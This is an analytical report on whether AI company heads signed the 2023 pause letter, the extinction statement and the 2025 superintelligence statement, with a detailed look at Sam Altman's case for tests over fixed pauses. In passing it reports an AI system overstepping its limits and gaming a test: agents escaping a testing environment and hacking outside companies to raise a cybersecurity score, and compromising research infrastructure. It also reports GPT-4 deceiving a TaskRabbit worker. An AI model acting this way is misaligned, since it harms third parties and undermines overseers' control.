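# How the heads of frontier AI companies answered the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

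## What the three documents asked for

Two non-profits published three texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and gathered signatures for them. In the *pause letter* of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the *extinction statement*, a single sentence that places the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *superintelligence statement*, which calls for a prohibition on *superintelligence*, AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement as chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but signed neither of the other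 two texts. By September 2026, several company heads had endorsed *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training.

*Frontier AI companies* train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (later SpaceXAI). A model begins as a very large collection of random numbers. In a *training run*, thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers a little at each step so that the model predicts the data better. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, which they call *compute*. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁴ operations a second need about 116 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. According to the Center for AI Safety, Google used roughly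 that much compute to train PaLM, its largest language model in mid-2023. The center's newsletter that June noted that a human brain may perform a similar number of operations in its first thirty years.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, campaigns on large-scale risks from new technologies. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank and reports more than 35 full-time staff. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does research and advocacy on AI risks that could affect whole societies. Its executive director is Dan Hendrycks.

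### The pause letter

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that took text and images as input and answered in text (Guzman, 2023). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the model performed at a human level on various professional and academic tests but was less capable than people in many real situations (as posted by Willison, 2023).

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. It reached the press on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers. According to the institute's reply to critics, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers first saw the text when the institute asked them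 to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and false names got onto the list before the institute tightened its checks. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute listed 31,810 by February 2026.

The central request was that every AI lab immediately stop training any model "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. A *pause*, here and in the later debate, is a halt to training models above some threshold, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. The request covered only training, so a company could have kept selling GPT-4 and its other existing products and continued most of its research. The Future of Life Institute explained this in the FAQ and added that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" with the means to train such models.

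The letter asked for a pause of at least six months but gave no clear rule for when it would end. It said developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that their risks will be manageable, a standard that could take years to meet. In the FAQ, the institute conceded that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would help to gather the political will for it. A lab that signed could therefore reasonably have worried about how long the pause would last.

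The pause letter defined its threshold by comparison with a product: systems "more powerful than GPT-4". When asked what this meant, the Future of Life Institute wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a certain size. A company knows this amount in advance from how many chips it sets aside and for how long, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until somebody has trained and tested it. The institute still gave no number, and critics emphasized the vagueness. The threshold would also have affected developers unequally. A developer whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training new ones until it matched GPT-4, while OpenAI would have had to hold back its next model immediately.

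The letter also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but it did not specify how to verify the pause or which developers counted as key actors. The words about key actors matter most for a chief executive, because they make it a request for a joint halt. A willingness to stop if the other developers also stop is a *conditional pause*, and an executive could arguably have signed the letter on that understanding.

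The reason for this clause is a *collective-action problem*, in which all would gain from restraint but each does better by not restraining itself. The Center for AI Safety gave traffic jams and overfishing as everyday examples. The Future of Life Institute believed that the heads of the leading labs would privately welcome a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Its evidence was thin, because it cited public comments in which lab leaders had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, and a person can want regulation without wanting to stop.

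If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter does not specify which governments or under what law.

The 2023 letter called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to jointly develop and adopt shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a very high standard, and stricter than the precedent in the letter's footnote, where the Future of Life Institute cited principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A car meets the OECD's standard, but it is hard to think of any complex machine that is safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

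The pause letter also asked developers to focus their research in the meantime on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, and to work with policymakers on new institutions. Its proposals included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks that distinguish synthetic material from real, a certification system, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. In the FAQ, the institute cited research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, as proof that scientists can stop. Researchers halted some of those experiments in the 1970s and agreed on rules for resuming them around a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

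One passage of the pause letter was aimed at OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a recent OpenAI post on how the company meant to handle human-level AI, had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute. The Future of Life Institute quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The reply is effective, but it stretches the passage. OpenAI had contemplated outside review and slower growth, which is close to what executives would later call pacing, so an executive could agree with the whole post and still reject a halt.

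### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers that day, including the heads of the three companies. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

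The sentence states a priority but sets no threshold or deadline and gives nobody in particular anything to do. Someone who thinks that all large training runs should end tomorrow can sign it, and so can someone who thinks that the best protection is for a careful company to build the most advanced AI first. Hendrycks went further in the press release, which the signatories did not sign. He wrote that reducing the risk "will require global action" and compared the effort needed to the one that states have made on nuclear war.

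David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement (CNN, 2023). The organisers kept it short deliberately. Hendrycks told Roose that they had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". He told O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, that a single sentence could unite scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely and how to prevent them. He also thought that many people in the field had worried in private and needed an occasion to say so. In its preamble, the Center for AI Safety describes the same purpose as creating "common knowledge", so that experts who took the danger seriously would learn how many others did, and would know that the others knew it too.

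The design suits that purpose, but it limits what anyone can infer from a signature, because the organisers had removed every clause on which a company head and a supporter of the pause letter might have disagreed.

### The superintelligence statement

The third text was launched publicly on 22 October 2025, though the Future of Life Institute dates it 22 September in its list of open letters. The earlier date may mark the start of a private round of signature-gathering. This is a guess, but it would fit the size of the opening list, which AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) put at more than 700 names. The number of signatures passed 15,000 on the day of the launch and was close to 65,000 around the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By February 2026 it had reached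 134,015.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in force until two conditions held: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike a pause, the prohibition has no end date, and it would be permanent if those conditions were never met.

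The statement gives no test for either condition. It leaves open which scientists would count towards a consensus, how large a majority would make it broad, and whether the public would consent through a referendum, a legislature or opinion polls. The institute published a poll of Americans with the launch. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the October launch despite the later date on the page, reported that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control, while 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which counts people with no opinion as opponents.

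The threshold is a level of ability. The preamble describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, it need only outperform all humans at *most* of them, a threshold that developers would cross sooner. Under either definition, a regulator could not tell before a training run whether the system would cross the threshold, whereas it could with a compute limit. Systems well short of the threshold would stay legal, and Hardin presented the initiative as support for controllable AI tools in fields such as health and energy.

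Russell, who signed both of the institute's texts, denied that the 2025 statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition well but not the second, because a company that had proved to scientists that its system was safe would still have to wait for the public to agree.

The text also does not specify who should impose the prohibition. Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that racing to build superintelligence should become so disreputable that the US government "just steps in". He had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers and did not expect them to sign. The Center for AI Safety reported that the policy writer Dean Ball had criticised the lack of detail on how anyone would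 carry out a moratorium, and that the blogger Scott Alexander had answered that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the detail.

A company that signed the pause letter and kept its word would have immediately faced a delay of at least six months to its next leading model. The effect of the superintelligence statement depends on what a company is trying to build. It would not have affected current products, but the institute wrote in the preamble that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence, and the head of such a company would have opposed his own plans by signing. The extinction statement did not require any company to stop, delay or pay for anything.

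| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 29 March 2023 (dated 22 March) | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 (listed under 22 September) |
| Act demanded | Halt the training of the most powerful models; write shared safety protocols | None; treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Who must act | All AI labs; governments if the labs do not act quickly | Nobody in particular | Not stated; Tegmark looked to the US government |
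| Threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4"; the FAQ suggests compute but gives no number | None | AI far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Duration | At least six months | None | No end date |
| Condition for lifting | No clear rule | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Cost to a signing company | Next leading model at least six months late; existing products unaffected | No direct cost | Loss of superintelligence as a goal until both conditions hold; current products unaffected |

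## Which executives signed, declined or said nothing

Nine executives have led the best-known AI developers, or the companies that own them, since 2023. Two signed the pause letter, five signed the extinction statement, and none seems to have signed the superintelligence statement. Only Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI in 2023, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are not among the known signers of any of the three.

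### What an absent name shows

An executive's name can be missing because nobody asked them to sign, because the company's lawyers objected, or because they agreed with the aim but disliked the wording. In the first days of the pause letter, even someone who had signed could be missing from the list. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed, but added that new signatures were still being vetted.

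Declining to sign does not necessarily show a lack of concern about AI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi recalled that he had declined to sign the March 2023 pause letter because he thought it deeply flawed. He later signed both of the other texts.

The best evidence that an executive refused to sign is their own criticism of the document. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's view that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Before that, the only evidence came from the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, whose spokesperson told Reuters, in a story that ThePrint carried, that Altman had not signed. That statement did not show whether he had rejected the letter, was still considering it or had never received it.

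An unanswered invitation is weaker evidence of opposition than open criticism, but it shows that the person had a choice. The institute did not publish the names of the people it approached in 2023. In 2025 Tegmark wrote to the heads of the major American developers. He did not name them, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI clearly fit the description, so their heads presumably had the chance to sign and did not.

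Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September 2023 that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and so had not halted their work. He may well be right, but he was an organiser explaining the behaviour of people who had turned him down or ignored him, and his explanation is a poor substitute for their own.

### The record, person by person

In the table, *signed* means that the organisers or a reporter confirmed the signature. *Declined with a stated reason* means that the person publicly explained, within months of the document's release, why they did not support what it asked for. *Declined without a reason* means that the person very probably received an invitation but did not sign and gave no reason. *No statement found* means that the person is not a known signer and that no public response from those months has come to light. General remarks about pauses made years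 later do not change an entry, because the person's view may have changed.

| Person | Organisation led | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Declined with a stated reason | Signed | Declined without a reason |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | No statement found | Signed | Declined without a reason |
| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind (Google DeepMind from April 2023) | No statement found | Signed | No statement found |
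| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter in March 2023; also xAI by 2025 | Signed | No statement found | Declined without a reason |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | No statement found | No statement found | Declined without a reason |
| Sundar Pichai | Google and its parent company, Alphabet | Declined with a stated reason | No statement found | No statement found |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
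| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection AI in 2023; Microsoft AI in 2025 | No statement found | Signed | No statement found |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI in 2023; had left by 2025 | Signed | Signed | No statement found |

The extinction statement has the clearest record. The Center for AI Safety's published list of signers includes Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman and Mostaque, all identified as chief executives. Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nadella are not among the several hundred people named. Nobody has published a list of the people the center invited, so the absence of these four does not show that they declined.

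Musk and Mostaque both signed the pause letter. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduced the top of the signature list, where Musk appears as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI. Musk signed before he announced his own AI company.

It is harder to tell which executives declined. Cheddar reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter and had "rejected the call for a voluntary industry pause". That statement names no individuals, so it doesn't establish what Nadella or Hassabis thought. Pichai told the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, two days after the letter reached the press, that he doubted a pause could work without governments.

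Amodei did not sign the pause letter. His entry for it is blank, although he is often counted among its opponents. He has since said a good deal about slowing down, and Fortune (2026) reported that he signed a July 2026 statement on the subject by AI company staff. His reported signing of that statement does not explain why he did not sign the 2023 letter.

The organisers' November 2025 count of signers by company is the best evidence on the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that nobody from the corporate leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had signed, and nobody at all from Meta or xAI. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk were therefore not among the signers. Futurism also noted that Suleyman, by then chief executive of Microsoft AI, had not signed, and that Musk had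 signed the institute's 2023 letter.

The evidence is weaker for Pichai, Nadella and Mostaque. Hardin does not list them among the notable signers, but a press release names only a few dozen of the many thousands who signed. Google and Microsoft each have one chief executive for the whole company and another for the main AI division, so Tegmark's letter to Google could have gone to Pichai or Hassabis, and a letter to Microsoft, if he wrote one, to Nadella or Suleyman. None of these four therefore counts as having declined.

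The institute counts Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), among the supporters of the prohibition. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, dated Zhang's signature to November 2025 and placed Z.ai among the eight major AI companies whose safety practices the institute grades. Zhang may have given up less by signing than Altman would have. In The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*, he called artificial superintelligence too vague a concept for a specific timeline and expected such systems to surpass people only in some respects by 2030. If he still held that view when he signed, he was agreeing to forgo something he did not expect to build soon. Still, he signed, and no chief executive of a leading American developer seems to have done so.

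By 31 March 2023, more than 1,800 chief executives had signed the pause letter, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nearly all of them must have run companies that the pause would not have affected.

### False names and how the organisers checked them

Altman's name appeared on the pause letter, but he had not signed it. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the press embargo ended. Altman's name was especially surprising because he seemed to be calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures "were fake" and that the staff had removed them and tightened their vetting as soon as they knew.

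The tighter vetting did not work at first. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended and the letter spread on Twitter, and the rapper Ja Rule then seemed to have signed too, with both names near the top. Other false names included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter, but he was speaking for himself, and his refusal does not show Zuckerberg's position.

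Reporters and organisers could check the famous names on the list one by one. Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list, which went too far given these checks.

The institute then stopped displaying new names while it caught up on verification. According to Carrier Management (2023), Aguirre said his organisation had independently verified all the top signers but that doing so for everyone "exceeds our capacity". A spokesperson for the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose executive director had signed, said a person now had to review each new name before it went up.

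The Future of Life Institute has since set out a procedure for vetting signatures on its open letters. Every signer has to pass an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of the vetting team. The institute labels signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed. Passing the email check shows only that somebody controls an address, so an unverified name listed with a company is weaker evidence than a verified one. The distinction matters little for chief executives, because reporters look into their signatures, but it matters more for junior employees.

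Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some genuine signers also "walked back their positions" soon after publication. The institute answered in its FAQ that not all signers agreed with it completely and that this was acceptable. A signature is therefore evidence of broad support for the letter, but poor evidence that the signer endorsed any one of its many requests.

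### Signers below the chief executives

A few employees of frontier companies publicly asked for a halt that their chief executives did not endorse. According to The Decoder, when the pause letter had 1,125 signatures, three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer had signed it, but nobody from OpenAI had. These early counts are less certain than the later ones because false names were getting onto the letter at the time.

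Slightly more employees of frontier AI companies signed the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, out of thousands at the three companies combined. The count leaves out former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the extinction statement while on OpenAI's policy staff. According to thezvi, he signed the superintelligence statement because he thought it "basically common sense".

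Far more employees had signed the extinction statement. The names that the Center for AI Safety displays include more than 60 people from Google DeepMind, more than two dozen from OpenAI and about fifteen from Anthropic, over a hundred in all. Many were senior:

| Company | Senior signers of the extinction statement | Did the chief executive sign? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba | Yes |
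| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei, president; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, co-founder; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer | Yes |
| Google and Alphabet | James Manyika, senior vice-president | Pichai not among the names |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | Nadella not among the names |
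| xAI | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu | Musk not among the names |

Some of the job titles date from after the letter's publication. Musk did not announce xAI until July 2023, so the two xAI co-founders listed either signed later or had their titles updated. The only Meta employees among the displayed names are a research scientist and a director of marketing science.

Senior people at Microsoft and Google signed, but the chief executives, Nadella and Pichai, did not, so neither company can have had a strict rule against signing. Nadella and Pichai may have disagreed with the sentence, or thought it enough that the people in charge of their technology had signed. At Google, those people included Hassabis, who ran its main AI laboratory.

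The fall from over a hundred employee signatures to fifteen has at least two plausible explanations. Staff at the three laboratories could sign the extinction statement alongside their chief executives, but signing the superintelligence statement meant openly opposing their employers' plans, so fear for their careers would have kept some employees from signing. Others must have thought a prohibition was a bad idea, and the signature counts don't show how many employees were in each group.

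## The objection that the pause letter was badly specified

Of the frontier company heads, Altman probably gave the most detailed public answer to the pause letter. He spoke by video to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April 2023, and testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Both times he agreed that more capable systems needed more safety work. He objected that the letter set its threshold in the wrong place and relied on a fixed period.

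### Altman's two answers

In an interview at MIT, the AI researcher Lex Fridman asked Altman about the letter. According to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders*, Altman agreed that caution was important and that "the safety bar has got to increase" as AI becomes more capable. But he complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance" about where developers should pause, and he did not think it was the best way to deal with the problem.

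Altman also objected to a specific claim in an earlier version of the letter, that OpenAI was training GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that sense. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* had quoted that draft, which listed "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to pause. The organisers cut the phrase from the final version, and WIRED had updated its story by the night of 29 March, so Altman was mocking an error the organisers had corrected two weeks earlier. Still, the error suggests that the organisers did not know what the leading company was training.

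Altman's other complaint is stronger. He said OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues", and that the letter had left them out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* pointed out that in late March OpenAI had released a plug-in that let GPT-4 browse the internet. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter, told the senators that within weeks of the plug-ins' release, somebody built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gives AI systems access to source code and the internet, and that he worried about the cybersecurity risks. This didn't require training a model larger than GPT-4, so the pause would not have covered it. Altman was right that the letter left out such work, but that is a reason to restrict more of what OpenAI was doing, which he did not propose at MIT.

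Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months or longer. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He said the focus should be on audits, *red teaming* (in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He did not know what developers would do when the six months ended, asking, "Do we pause for another six?" He wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for releasing GPT-4 rather than adopt "a calendar-clock pause".

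Altman did not rule out stopping. He expected that OpenAI would at times "find something that we don't understand" and need to pause, but said it had not seen anything like that yet. When Hawley pressed him, he said he knew of nothing that made training the next model look dangerous in itself, before any release, but added that this "may happen."

### Tests or dates

Altman's case against a fixed pause comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

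1. The danger of a model depends on what it can do.
2. A date does not track what a model can do, so six months of waiting does not make the next model safer.
3. Tests and audits can show what a model can do, and do so well enough to decide whether to go ahead.
4. Developers should therefore have to pass tests, and should not have to wait for a fixed time.

Danger depends mostly on capability, although Auto-GPT shows that it also depends on what people connect a model to. The Future of Life Institute would have agreed, and had suggested training compute as a measure of capability. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that the government would have to lower the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred thresholds based on capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate.

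At MIT, he had given another reason not to rely on compute. "I think we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models", he said, and developers would improve them in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). If he was right, a limit on the size of training runs would miss much of the progress that worried the signatories.

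Capability thresholds were also hard to specify. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman suggested a model that could persuade or manipulate people, and one that could help create new biological agents. GPT-4 had arguably crossed the first threshold already. The Future of Life Institute noted that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, a user could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Altman's examples were no more precise than the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", though he was speaking off the cuff and had offered to send a more careful answer.

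OpenAI was also partly responsible for the letter's vague threshold. In the GPT-4 technical report, which Gizmodo quoted, the company withheld the model's size and training compute for reasons of competition and safety. Without the compute figure, the institute could only have guessed at a limit that matched GPT-4. Altman could have supplied much of the missing technical nuance by publishing that figure.

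The second premise is true of a date alone, but the letter also called for shared safety protocols and outside audits. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* reported that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, said there were "no literal proposals in the actual moratorium", which was therefore an overstatement. Altman also wanted audits and standards. OpenAI's later post *AI progress and recommendations* recommended that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles, which is close to what the letter proposed they do during the pause.

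Altman's question about what happens after six months is a much better criticism, because the letter had no clear rule for ending the pause. The letter could have set the pause to end when a named body adopted a set of tests, or after a maximum period if that body failed to adopt them. Altman could have offered to sign on those terms, but he does not seem to have done so.

Altman had also been more open to rules tied to dates before the letter. The limit on compute growth that OpenAI suggested in its February 2023 post would restrict how much larger next year's training run could be, regardless of how this year's model did on tests. But the same post called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, so Altman already preferred standards before the letter and did not invent that preference as an excuse for not signing.

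The weakest premise is that tests would work. A model cannot literally pass a test before it is trained, because it does not exist yet. A developer can test the previous model, forecast what a larger one will be able to do, and run checks during training, but none of these rules out surprises. Altman was more specific about testing before release. He told Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems, require independent audits, and make a model pass specific tests "before it can be deployed into the world". One test would be whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) also suggested licensing or registration for developing such models, but the tests he described there were also for the period before release.

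Marcus, who had signed the letter, partly agreed with him. He told Hawley that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that the moratorium should apply to deployment until developers had good *safety cases*, documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. He would have let a company release a new model to a million people, but required outside review before a release to a hundred million.

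However, rules about release do not cover harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. For example, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

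The tests were also immature. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its plan for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks from its models, came out on 18 December, seven months after the hearing and almost nine after the letter's date. In it, OpenAI wrote that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI "has fallen far short of where we need to be". This supports Altman's doubts about a six-month deadline, but it also counts against him, because he had asked the senators to rely on standards that depended on the same immature science.

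So the signatories and Altman really disagreed about what developers should do while good tests are missing. The signatories wanted training to wait until developers could justify confidence that a system was safe, whereas Altman wanted it to continue until someone found a reason to stop. He told Hawley, "We don't see reasons to not train a new one." If the tests miss most dangers, Altman's rule would allow almost any model to be trained, while the letter's rule could block a harmless one for years.

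Altman's licensing proposal fits the letter's rule better than it fits his own. Senator Peter Welch remarked at the hearing that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence, and Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy." A company has to satisfy the regulator before it starts building a reactor. If the same had applied to AI, developers would have had to pause, for an unknown length of time, any model above the threshold until an agency existed and had licensed it. Altman did not say what developers should do in the meantime.

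Altman did correctly predict that OpenAI would find a reason to stop. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest deployment models for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This is very close to the kind of pause he had described to Hawley. It also shows the risk of waiting for a discovery before pausing, since the agents had already done the damage.

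When Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks after the hearing, Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the 22-word statement hardly contained more nuance than the pause letter. But this isn't much of an inconsistency, because the statement didn't ask anyone to stop work and so didn't need to specify which work to stop.

### Whom a pause would have bound

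A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have run from 22 March to 22 September 2023. At least three companies were training or planning models that might have exceeded GPT-4.

OpenAI had the least to stop. Altman told the senators under oath that it had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, so training would start in mid-November at the earliest. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported that he was still calling the model "nowhere close" in June. The same article mentioned a February analysis by Morgan Stanley that conflicted with his account, but a sworn statement from the head of the company is better evidence than an outside bank's view. If he told the truth, a pause of exactly six months would not have delayed GPT-5. Even a pause that lasted until OpenAI published its own framework on 18 December would have delayed the start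 of training by about a month at most.

Google had more at stake. In May it said that its new AI division, Google DeepMind, was still training a model called Gemini, and it announced the finished model that December. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini, took about 5 × 10²⁵. On those figures, a limit set at GPT-4's compute would have stopped the Gemini Ultra run about two-fifths of the way through. Google would not have known when to stop, because OpenAI had kept its figure secret. It is unclear how much of the run took place before 22 September, though the December announcement suggests that a good part of it did.

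Whether a pause covered a planned Anthropic model could have depended on how the pause was defined. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on fundraising documents in which the company described a future model, provisionally called Claude-Next. Anthropic expected it to be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, to cost about a billion dollars over 18 months, and to need on the order of 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A pause based on compute might therefore have allowed Claude-Next, while one based on capability would have prohibited it. Anthropic was still raising the money, so it may not have been ready to start the training run by September in any case.

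| Developer | Work under way or planned in spring 2023 | Likely effect of a pause until 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: no run planned before mid-November | None, unless the pause was extended |
| OpenAI | Plug-ins and other additions to GPT-4 | None; the letter did not cover them |
| Google | Gemini, in training by May | Probably a halt or delay to the largest version |
| Anthropic | Claude-Next, still raising money | Probably little; depends on whether compute or capability sets the threshold |

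The pause would thus have mainly affected Google, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI. A strict six-month pause would not have set back Altman's next model and might have held back his strongest competitor, so protecting that model is a less plausible reason for his refusal to sign. He more plausibly worried that the pause would be extended, or that signing would concede that outsiders could decide when OpenAI trained its models. He may also simply have believed what he said about standards. It is unclear from his public remarks which of these mattered most.

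### What "not training GPT-5" conceded

Altman's statement meant that OpenAI had not begun the main training run for the model it intended to call GPT-5, not that it had stopped making its AI more capable. The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) called confusing the two the "fallacy of version numbers". Companies choose version numbers largely for marketing, so the numbers are a poor measure of progress. OpenAI could still refine GPT-4, connect it to other software or release a GPT-4.5. It could also collect data, buy chips and run smaller experiments for the next model, all of which the pause letter would have allowed.

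No one outside OpenAI could check the statement either, because the company did not publish what it was running on its chips. But by Altman's account, OpenAI went the six months without training GPT-5 only because it was not ready to.

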